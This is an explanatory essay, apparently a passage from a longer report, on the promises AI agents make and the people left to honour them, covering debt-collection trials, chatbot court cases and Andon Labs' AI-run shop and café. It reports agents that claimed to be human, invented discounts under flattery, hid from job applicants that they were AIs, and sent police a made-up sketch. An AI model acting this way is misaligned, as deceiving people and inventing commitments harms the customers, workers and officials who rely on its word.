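A promise matters more when keeping it requires giving something up. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls from a Chinese lender to people who had missed a loan payment for the second time. The lender took a random tenth of the larger debts and assigned half of them to AI callers, which started calling on the second day after the due date and handed over to people on the sixth. People handled the other half from the start. The AI callers followed scripts and spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic.

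Both kinds of caller tried to get the borrower to promise to pay. These are the results of the first call that each borrower answered on the first day of calling:

| Of every 100 borrowers who answered | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to pay | 44 | 65 |
| Promised, and paid that day | 15 | 35 |
| Made no promise, but paid that day | 12 | 10 |

Borrowers made fewer promises to the company's AI and were less likely to keep them. Of those who promised the AI they would pay, 34% paid the company that day, compared with 54% of those who promised a person.

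Some of this difference comes from how the lender counted promises. The AI callers recorded a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, while human callers also accepted the next day. This raises the number of promises made to people, but it should also have lowered the share of those promises paid the same day, and that share was higher than for the AI. The AI also misheard some borrowers. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as promises and found no promise in 16 of them. If those 16% paid as often as other borrowers who hadn't promised, the true rate of kept promises would be about 37%, still far below 54%.

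The lender randomised who called but not who promised, so it is harder to rule out that different sorts of people made promises to the two callers. The human callers were also better at the job. They talked for 47 seconds on average, compared with the AI's 28, and they could deal with complicated answers. A current model would probably do better than these scripts from 2021 and 2022. Choi and colleagues treat weaker feelings of obligation as one likely cause among several.

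The AI calls also had a lasting effect on repayment. By the fifth day, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of what it owed. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but a year later this group had still repaid about 1% less. Its members were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person also paid less at first, but that difference disappeared within days. Choi and colleagues can't rule out that a human caller as ineffective as the AI would have had the same lasting effect.

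### When people learn that the other party is an AI

Knowing that they are dealing with an AI can matter a great deal when people are asked to agree to something, though it seemed to matter little in the persuasion trials. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The AI did as well as skilled salespeople when it didn't disclose that it was an AI. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, its success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

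The people who played against GPT-5.2 also knew that it was an AI, and they cooperated with it very well. This may be because they had to stay and could earn more by cooperating, whereas a customer can end a sales call in the first ten seconds. The players could also see whether the model did what it had proposed. Labelling a partner as an AI may matter even less in groups. According to its subtitle, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the labels on partners did not, at least when people saw only anonymous totals.

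None of these experiments tests what happens when people learn only after agreeing that they were dealing with an AI. If the volunteer promised to make her calls, believing that a staff member had asked her, and found out a week later that no such person exists, she might feel that the promise no longer counts.

### Obligation to the agent or to the people behind it

People often keep an agreement because it suits them. When it doesn't, they may still feel they owe something to the agent that asked, or to the person or firm behind it. Whom they feel they owe affects who can call the agreement off. For example, a volunteer who feels she owes her help to the agent might not stop when the person behind it tells her to.

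Project Deal can't distinguish these explanations, because every agent acted for a colleague. The deal closest to an exception began when an employee called Mikaela told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The seller brought them in, and Anthropic now keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf. In a sense the seller kept a bargain for an AI's benefit, but the deal was Mikaela's and she paid for it.

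To separate people's response to a machine from their response to whoever benefits, an experimenter has to keep the machine the same and change who benefits. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment that did this with 1,198 people. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one more generous than the other. In some versions, the partner had first done something that helped or hurt them. The researchers told different groups different things about where the partner's money would go.

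| Partner, and who received its money | Share of choices that were generous |
|---|---|
| A person | 30% |
| A machine, with the money going to an uninvolved person | 24% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, which kept the money | 13% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14% |

People were more generous to a machine when a human would receive the money. Generosity rose from 9% to 24%, nearly three quarters of the way to the 30% for a human partner. People also repaid kindness from a machine about as readily as from a person if a human would receive the money, but not at all if no human would.

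This is the clearest evidence that people feel obligated to other people rather than to the machine. The only hint of an obligation to the machine itself is a four-point difference between a machine that kept the money and one whose money went to nobody. The difference is small, and von Schenk and colleagues think some of the generosity that helped no human came from confusion or from wanting to look good to the experimenters. But their machines never spoke to anyone or asked for a promise, so the result may not apply to an agent that has exchanged friendly emails with someone for a month.

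The debt experiment did the reverse, keeping the firm the same and changing the caller. If borrowers had felt obliged only to the lender, and the callers had been equally skilled, borrowers should have kept their promises equally often whoever heard them. They kept promises to the AI less often. A simpler explanation than a sense of obligation to the AI is that borrowers owed the lender, and that breaking your word is less unpleasant when no person heard you give it. Von Schenk and colleagues found a similar effect, with generosity six points lower when the money reached a human through a machine.

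People who don't know who is behind a machine seem to assume whatever is convenient. Among participants who were told nothing about the money, 42% said afterwards that nobody received it. Only 18% of people who read the same instructions without playing thought so. The players had a motive to believe it, because it made keeping the money easier to justify. An agent that doesn't say whom it works for may therefore get less help, and the people who let it down may not realise they are letting down a charity.

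None of these experiments released people from a promise, although that would be the most direct way to find out whom they think they owe. A charity could have an agent ask a hundred volunteers to make calls, then send those who agreed a note saying that the calls were no longer needed. Half would get the note from the treasurer and half from the agent. If the treasurer's note stopped many more people than the agent's did, that would suggest that the volunteers thought they had made their promise to the charity.

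## Legal rulings on promises made by AI

People may keep an AI's bargains out of self-interest or loyalty to the person or company it acts for. A court can also order that person or company to keep them. Few such disputes have reached a judge so far, and the sums have been small.

### A refund on bereavement fares

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the date on the ticket.

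The chatbot's reply was wrong. It linked to another page on the airline's site, which stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket that day and the return ticket five days later, for a total of 1,640.36 Canadian dollars. An employee had said by phone that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and kept writing to the airline for months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and made a note so that the airline could update it, but the two sides never agreed on a refund.

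Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced the text.

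Rivers based the decision on negligent misrepresentation. To win on this ground, a claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A contract claim would have depended on whether the airline had promised the discount, and could have succeeded even if Moffatt would have taken the same flights anyway.

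Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare, treated the reduced fare as what the flights were worth, and ordered Air Canada to pay the difference. Moffatt therefore ended up with roughly what the chatbot had offered. The order totaled $812.02, with $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages look $20 too low because of two addition errors in the decision, which understates the combined cost of the two tickets by $10 and overstates the sum of one reduced fare's parts by $10.

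Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court, and that the tribunal's rulings do not bind courts in Canada or elsewhere. Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on people's liability for pre-programmed tools. The chatbot's messages still clearly had a lasting effect, since the airline was ordered to pay fifteen months after the conversation. Fixing the chatbot in the meantime would not have reduced what the airline owed.

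### How a promise can bind without anyone approving it

The conference agent promised the speaker £600 for a talk, so the speaker would naturally claim under a contract. The charity might reply that nobody there agreed to the fee, but this argument is weaker than it sounds.

If the treasurer told the agent to offer up to £600, the agent had what lawyers call actual authority. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a principal can give an AI agent this authority through instructions and settings, or by repeatedly letting it do the same sort of task. If the treasurer had privately set a limit of £400 and the agent offered £600 anyway, the speaker could rely on apparent authority, the rule that a principal is bound by what it led others reasonably to believe its agent could agree to. The speaker could reasonably believe the agent was allowed to offer £600 because the charity gave it an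 email account in the charity's name and set it to book speakers, £600 is an ordinary fee, and the speaker cannot see the agent's instructions.

His belief has to come from something the charity did. If the agent had written "I am authorised to agree to any fee you like", that sentence alone would add nothing, because an agent can't give itself authority by claiming to have it.

Agency law developed for human agents, and software is not a legal person. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts can apply apparent authority to chatbots without treating them as people, since the rule depends on what the business led customers to believe. She thinks this puts the risk on the right party, because the business chose the chatbot and can supervise it, while customers cannot check whether a promise is authorised.

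Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by treating the software as its user's tool. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to messages, without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person. Two programs can also form one, even if nobody knew what the programs did or what terms they reached. The Commissioners explain in their notes that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

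The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act discuss online bookshops and automatic reordering of stock, but they also anticipate programs that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they leave it to courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". The act applies only between people who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement. Ordinary law determines the terms of the contract.

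The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a newer template that the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever the parties agreed on. If they agreed on no one, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is surprising. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the email to the speaker, all of these point to the charity rather than to the company that trained the model. Article 7 settles only whose action it was, and whether that person has to pay still depends on ordinary law.

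A statement can create liability even if it promises nothing. The agent told the hall manager to expect 120 people. If the charity was careless about that figure and she hired extra bar staff because of it, she might have a claim like Moffatt's. American courts also sometimes enforce a promise without a full contract because someone foreseeably relied on it. English courts are more reluctant to do this.

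The charity has much less legal power over the volunteer. She gets nothing in return for making the phone calls, so her promise is probably not a contract, and she can stop whenever she likes. An agent's messages can therefore create legal duties for its principal but none for many of the people who continue the work.

### A Chinese court's refusal to enforce a promise

In June 2025, a man named Liang used an AI system to look up a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system insisted that it was right. It offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, City News Service reports. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

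The court dismissed his claim around the start of 2026, and Gowling WLG, a law firm, reports that neither side appealed. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the judges reasoned that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding expression of intent. They added that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

If an AI's lack of legal personality were enough to defeat a claim, the speaker would lose his fee however clearly the charity had wanted to hire him, because the conference agent has no legal personality either. The American act avoids this result by relying on the intention of the person who uses the machine. The point about authority is more persuasive. Liang was asking about a university, and a developer that offers a tool for looking things up has hardly led its users to believe that it will pay them for wrong answers. Air Canada's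 chatbot, by contrast, was answering questions about the airline's own fares. A court that applied apparent authority could reject Liang's claim and enforce the speaker's without contradicting itself.

### Ways out of a promise

Until the speaker accepts, the charity has only made him an offer, which it can normally withdraw as long as the withdrawal reaches him before he accepts. Under section 15 of the American act, an email counts as received once it enters the inbox the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has opened it. Ordinary contract law then determines the email's effect.

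The same rule applies to the agent's inbox. If the speaker accepts on Thursday, his email counts as received even though the charity switched the agent off on Tuesday and nobody is reading its mail. The charity may then have a contract it doesn't know about. To avoid this, somebody has to go through the agent's sent folder and write to the people who might still accept.

Whether a Toronto car dealership was bound by its chatbot's offer depended partly on whether the customer had accepted it. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his BMW X3 back to the dealership, and the chatbot, Quinn, offered him 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on his loan. A sales consultant later told him that Quinn was an AI and that the offer was now $20,000. The Miami Herald reports that he had accepted the first figure, while The Drive reports that he had made a slightly higher counteroffer. A counteroffer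 ordinarily counts as a rejection, which would have left the dealership free to offer less. A lawyer whom the Canadian broadcaster CBC consulted thought it was still reasonable to believe there was a deal, since the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". The dealership paid the full amount after reporters took up the story, so no judge had to decide whether the offer was binding.

Once the other side has accepted, the principal may still escape if the promise was an obvious mistake. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it produces. Article 8, which countries can leave out when they enact the model law, makes an exception. The other side may not rely on the system's action if both of these are true:

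- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the agent had offered the speaker £60,000 for an hour's talk at a small housing conference, both conditions would probably be met. If it had offered £900, he would have had no reason to suspect anything, and the charity would probably have to pay.

The first condition may become harder to satisfy as people learn more about language models. A charity that knows its agent sometimes invents figures can hardly be astonished when it invents one. But speakers know this too, so they have more reason to question a strange offer. In the guide, both conditions depend on the particular action and its circumstances. This seems sensible, because a charity can know that its agent makes mistakes without expecting it to offer £60,000.

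The American act has no special rule for an agent's own errors, so the ordinary law of mistake applies, where one factor is whether the other side had reason to know of the error. But the act gives extra protection to people who make a mistake while dealing with a machine. Someone who orders ten conference tickets instead of one can cancel the order if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the tickets or follow the charity's instructions for them, and not have benefited from them.

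The charity could also have prevented the problem by telling the speaker the limits of the agent's authority before he relied on it. If the email had included a line such as "only our treasurer can agree a fee, and she will write to you herself", it would have been unreasonable for him to treat the £600 as settled. A notice on the charity's website would help much less. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy in its answer, and the airline still lost. Hinojosa would go further and give no weight to boilerplate disclaimers, because the business has presented the chatbot as its official voice. That seems right for a general warning that the chatbot may make mistakes, since it doesn't help a customer work out which answers to doubt. It is less convincing for a plain statement that the chatbot can't agree prices.

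What the charity owes the speaker therefore depends on the email he received and on how soon the charity writes to him again.

| Situation when the charity cancels | What it probably owes |
|---|---|
| He has not yet accepted £600 | Nothing |
| He has accepted £600 | The fee, perhaps less whatever he can earn elsewhere that day |
| He has accepted £60,000 | Nothing, if he ought to have noticed the mistake |
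| He has accepted £600, but the email said only the treasurer could agree it | Nothing, unless she has confirmed it |

If the speaker has accepted the offer of £600 and gives his talk in May, the treasurer has to pay him, even if she doesn't want to and the agent stopped running long before. Her payment is therefore no evidence that she shares the agent's aim.

The gym that let an agent offer half price for a year is in a worse position. Cancelling the discount on Monday, after 80 people have signed up, would probably break 80 contracts. Half-price offers are common at gyms, so none of those people had any reason to suspect a mistake.

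### The shop whose chatbot invented a discount

In February 2026 the owner of a small British online shop asked for legal advice on Reddit. His chatbot was supposed to answer customers' questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., and it had done so without trouble for over six months. Then, by the owner's account, which dev.ua reports, a customer spent an hour talking to it. The customer got the chatbot to demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and acted impressed. The chatbot invented a discount code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

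The code didn't work at the checkout, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of over £8,000 and typed the code into the comments box. When the owner objected, the customer threatened to sue. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, he expected to pay £1,600.

The customer could argue that the code was an offer, that he accepted it by placing his order, and that the shop took his deposit. The shop also put the chatbot on its own website to deal with customers, and shops do give discounts. This argument might well succeed for a discount of 10%, or perhaps even the original 25%.

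The customer's case is much weaker at an 80% discount. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions overnight has not obviously led anyone to believe that the chatbot can sell stock at a fifth of the price. The customer also watched the discount rise as he flattered the chatbot, and he learned before paying that the code was invalid. Neither the American act nor the UNCITRAL model law governs a sale by a British shop, but English courts have long refused to hold a seller to a price that the buyer knew was a mistake. His claim would probably also fail under Article 8 of the model law, because the owner could not reasonably have expected the discount and the customer had good reason to know that.

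A misrepresentation claim like Moffatt's would not have helped the shop's customer much either, because it would compensate him only for what he lost by believing the chatbot. Moffatt asked an ordinary question, got a plausible answer and spent over $1,600 because of it. The shop's customer had paid only a deposit, so he lost almost nothing once he had it back. Only a contract would entitle him to goods worth £8,000 for £1,600.

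The dispute never went to court. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. We have only his side, and the customer might describe events differently. But if his account is accurate, the shop kept its goods because somebody noticed the order before it went out. If software had accepted the code from the comments box and dispatched the goods overnight, the owner would have had to try to get them back.

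### Agents that negotiate and buy

The problem extends beyond chatbots that answer customers to agents that people send to shop for them. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled on an agent from the AI company Perplexity that shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges lifted an order barring the agent from Amazon's site. They reasoned that when a user gives the agent a task there, the user is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

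Treating the agent's act as the user's fits both the American act and the UNCITRAL model law. But the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-access law, which was originally written against hacking. They did not decide whether a user has to pay for something the agent bought by mistake. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, points out that the judges also left retailers free to enforce their own terms of service and to bring other claims in contract and tort.

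FBT Gibbons, a firm that advises on this kind of commerce, lists several questions as still open. One is whether an agent's click on "accept" binds the person it acts for. Section 14 suggests it can, at least in the states that have adopted it, but allowing such contracts doesn't settle whether a user authorised a particular purchase. It is also unclear how much power people give an agent when they connect it to their account, and who pays when it buys the wrong product or exceeds its instructions. An article on Mondaq argues that many apparent disputes about whether a contract exists will really be about whose agent acted and what that person had authorised. If so, sellers may need better records of buyers' agents than most now keep.

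The rules on mistake are especially hard to apply when both sides use agents. Suppose the speaker had an agent too, and it accepted £60,000 within a second, without either person seeing the figure. The charity could escape the contract under Article 8 if the speaker ought to have known that the offer was an error, but he didn't know there was an offer. While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from how they designed their system and the circumstances in which they put it to work, but decided to leave the matter to judges. A judge might ask what the speaker would have thought if he had read the email, or whether he had told his agent to accept anything above £500 without question. The charity's case looks good on the first approach and less certain on the second.

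## Business trials with staff and suppliers

An agent that runs a business makes new commitments every day while people are still acting on the old ones. It tells staff when to come in, orders stock that somebody has to unpack, and agrees terms with suppliers who expect to hear from it again. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up with about eight employees, has put agents in charge of several small businesses that handle real money. The trials had no matching shop run by a human for comparison, and the company stepped in when it saw fit, so they are closer to observations than experiments. But they last for months, whereas Anthropic's employees met at a single party to settle all the deals their agents had made.

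### Promises from a vending machine

The trials began in Anthropic's office with Project Vend. Anthropic and Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine, named the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Project Vend* that Claudius could keep notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, a newer model with better tools brought in more revenue, but Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and imposters.

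By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with over 500 users. The company's *Safety Report* (2025) describes some of the promises its agents made there. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1. When a customer asked whether that included a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent added one to his order for $1.

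The same agent sold $50 of credit for every $1. A customer asked to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent agreed. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, which left him about $49,000 to spend without having paid anything.

After someone asked whether the happy hour made financial sense, the agent compared about $493,000 in costs with $40 in revenue. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The Cybertruck customer had little reason to complain, since he must have known that the price was a mistake, but someone who had ordered a $3 snack for $1 would have had a better case.

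Andon Labs could easily back out of these promises because a person still had to make each purchase. Pranksters copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell them MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody at the company placed the order. A human reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms. But nobody checked messages to customers before they were delivered. Andon Labs could refuse to buy the truck, but the customer had already read that he was getting one.

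### A shop and a café

The vending machines led to shops and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 with Luna in charge. On 18 April, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm.

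Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from 13 days after the opening, reports a new book club and consignment deals with local artists. On consignment, artists leave their work at the shop and get paid only when it sells, so somebody has to keep track of each print while it hangs there. The post is the agent's own account, and Andon Labs' earlier agents tended to make things up, so the artists' accounts would help to check it.

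Mona found a source of coffee beans, hired baristas, managed the accounts and applied for food permits, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

| What the agent arranged | Agent | Who then had something to do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Luna and Mona | Shop staff and baristas, who turn up for shifts |
| Consignment deals | Luna | Artists, who wait to hear what has sold |
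| A mural | Luna | A painter |
| Stock and ingredients | Luna and Mona | Suppliers, and the staff who unpack the deliveries |
| Permits | Mona | Officials, who process the applications |

Some of the largest commitments still needed a person. Andon Labs signed the shop's three-year lease and owes the rent, although Luna's post says the company "gave me a real lease". The company also signed for the café, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, and it formally employs the shop's staff on guaranteed pay. Luna had more freedom to spend with its card. It ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 extras on sale.

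The shop will probably run out of money before its lease ends. It started with $100,000 and had $61,186 five months later, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which was relaying a report in *Time*. At that rate of loss, about $7,800 a month, the account would be empty after 13 months, with nearly two years left on the lease. The early months probably included a lot of one-off spending, so the money may last longer. But if Andon Labs switched Luna off tomorrow, it would still have to deal with a landlord, several employees and a wall of other people's prints. Obligations like these can make an operator reluctant to stop an agent.

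The staff would also need to be taught to run the shop. The Next Web reports that in June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a digital psychiatry division at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, each tried to buy a mug. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. An employee was in the shop but wasn't authorised to take cash or a card. Torous and Noorily spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sometimes didn't reply and sent payment links that failed, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

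The treasurer mainly needed a list of the conference agent's promises in order to take over from it. The shop assistant could see what the customers wanted but wasn't allowed to sell it to them, so an operator also has to give people the authority to carry on without the agent.

### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

In the summer of 2026, the AI boss Luna dismissed a human employee, the first such dismissal Andon Labs knows of. It began with a rule Luna had written months earlier and then forgotten.

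Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it started hiring, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder. Anyone who arrived late without an excuse three times in 30 days would get a formal written warning, and could lose their job if they kept doing it. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs puts it. Agents like Luna can process only a limited amount of text at once, and they lose track of older material unless something prompts them to look it up.

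One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs' write-up of 14 August, which Barmann (2026) quotes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes an employee who "keeps showing up late" and leaves the shop closed for hours. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna also approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew the approval, but the employee bought them anyway. When the employee announced a second trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

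Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass. Colleagues said it had told staff not to worry too much about being late, but The Next Web reports that Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training. Both accounts may be true, since a manager can complain about lateness one week and excuse it the next. Luna took no action that threatened the employee's job.

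According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and noticed the pattern. ifeng reports that Luna first suggested a formal talk or a written warning. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs staff replied that they had already had several serious talks with the employee in person, without success.

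People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it. Luna then quickly looked for a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

So saying that an AI fired somebody on its own initiative overstates what happened. Asking a manager whether an employee is really the right fit hints at the answer. Luna also suggested something milder at first, and changed its recommendation because of something people told it. Andon Labs acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge".

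The company also replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones hesitated more. The replays are useful evidence of what models decide once they are considering the problem, but weaker evidence of whether they would have remembered the handbook, which Luna failed to do.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have fired this person much earlier. If he is right, Luna's management mainly let the employee keep the job longer.

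### How the rule outlasted Luna's memory of it

The attendance rule lasted because it was stored outside Luna's working memory, in a handbook that Luna could still search, and because people at Andon Labs knew there were guidelines to look for. Luna did not apply the rule for months, but the rule could still contribute to someone losing their job as soon as a person brought it up.

This is awkward for employees, who can't see what their manager has forgotten. Suppose a new employee reads in Luna's handbook in April that three late arrivals will bring a warning. She is late three times in May and hears nothing, and in June Luna tells her not to worry about it. By July she could reasonably think the rule no longer applies. Then Luna finds the handbook and goes by what it says, although the employee has been relying on the more recent message. A human manager can be inconsistent too, but will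 usually remember having told her it was fine.

Employees can also keep following a rule after the agent has forgotten it. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna saw camera images of an employee using a phone during a slow hour and responded by tightening the handbook's phone rule. If Luna later lost that rule too, a conscientious employee might keep her phone in her bag for the rest of the year because nobody had told her the rule was no longer enforced.

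The dismissal might well have happened without the handbook. Andon Labs' staff had already spoken to the employee several times, and the company's co-founder thought the dismissal overdue. The people who carried it out had their own reasons and used Luna's rule mostly as a justification. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision, but it didn't think this was one because the policy had been clearly stated.

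It is also hard to learn from this shop how workers in general would treat an agent's rules. One of the dismissed employee's colleagues told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes others who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". But all of them had guaranteed pay and a human employer who had promised to overrule anything unethical. Workers whose income depended on an agent's opinion of them would probably read its handbook more carefully.

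Nearly everything known about the dismissal also comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in how people see it. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* describes the company's business as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", so a story about an AI that makes its own staffing decisions is good advertising for the company. Barmann says the shop has no clear purpose other than marketing.

Still, the basic events are probably right. The company published a good deal that makes Luna look bad, including the company's own part in the decision, and a colleague separately confirmed the firing and said the employee had been unreliable. The details are less certain, and news reports disagree even on which Claude model was running the shop (The Star says Opus 4.8 and The Next Web says Sonnet 4.6). This is also one dismissal at one shop, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents forget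 the rules they give people.

### Mistaken orders in Stockholm

Mona's staff had to deal with orders that made no sense. Willison (2026) relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that in the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases.

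The baristas were a good safeguard against the oven plan because they knew about eggs and worked beside the oven. They were less useful against the mistaken order, because an agent can place an order in seconds and café staff may not be able to notice the mistake until someone opens the box.

To reverse an order, an agent has to write to the supplier again before the van is loaded. Marking the message "urgent" may help once or twice, but the supplier still has to fix a mistake it didn't make. Ten minutes spent on one café's tomatoes is a small loss, but if a wholesaler had 60 customers whose agents each made one such mistake a week, it would lose ten hours a week, and its staff would soon stop trusting messages marked "urgent".

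Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of Willison's post, treats this burden on outsiders as a more serious problem than the silly orders. A wholesaler can stop dealing with a troublesome café, but the police have to process the permit applications they receive.

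### People who had not agreed to take part

Neither the police nor the suppliers volunteered for a trial of AI management. In San Francisco, some people agreed to work with Luna without knowing what they were agreeing to, because Luna often didn't tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco shop run by artificial intelligence*, some found out when they asked it to turn on its camera. It was no more open with the suppliers it approached for prints and for catering at the opening.

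Luna explained that mentioning it in a job advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That seems a strong reason to mention it. If good applicants would turn the job down once they knew who was running the shop, they should find out before they give up other work to take it.

A painter who worked on the shop complained that the people behind it "are putting us through their AI experiments". The painter still finished the smiling face on the wall for Luna's project, as "just a worker trying to do a job".

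Andon Labs argues that AI-run businesses are coming whether or not anyone wants them, so it would rather study them first. This defence has some merit, because problems like the forgotten handbook might never have come up in a simulation, and it is better to discover them at a shop with guaranteed wages than at one without. People might also behave differently if they all knew about the trial, which would make the results a worse guide to ordinary businesses.

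But this defends running the shop, and it doesn't follow that applicants should have to guess who is interviewing them. A line in the job advert would have let them decide for themselves. The police are a harder case because they can't really opt out. For them, Andon Labs could have had somebody in Stockholm compare Mona's sketch with the street outside before it went to the police. The company had already used this kind of check on its vending machines, where a person stopped the email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before anybody there had to read it.

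## Trials of agents that email strangers

In the AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI agents access to the internet, nobody at first checked the agents' emails before they reached strangers. The non-profit Sage started the experiment in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. By the time Asterisk published *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents running eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, a Google account and access to a group chat. The project gives them open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, and publishes nearly everything they do.

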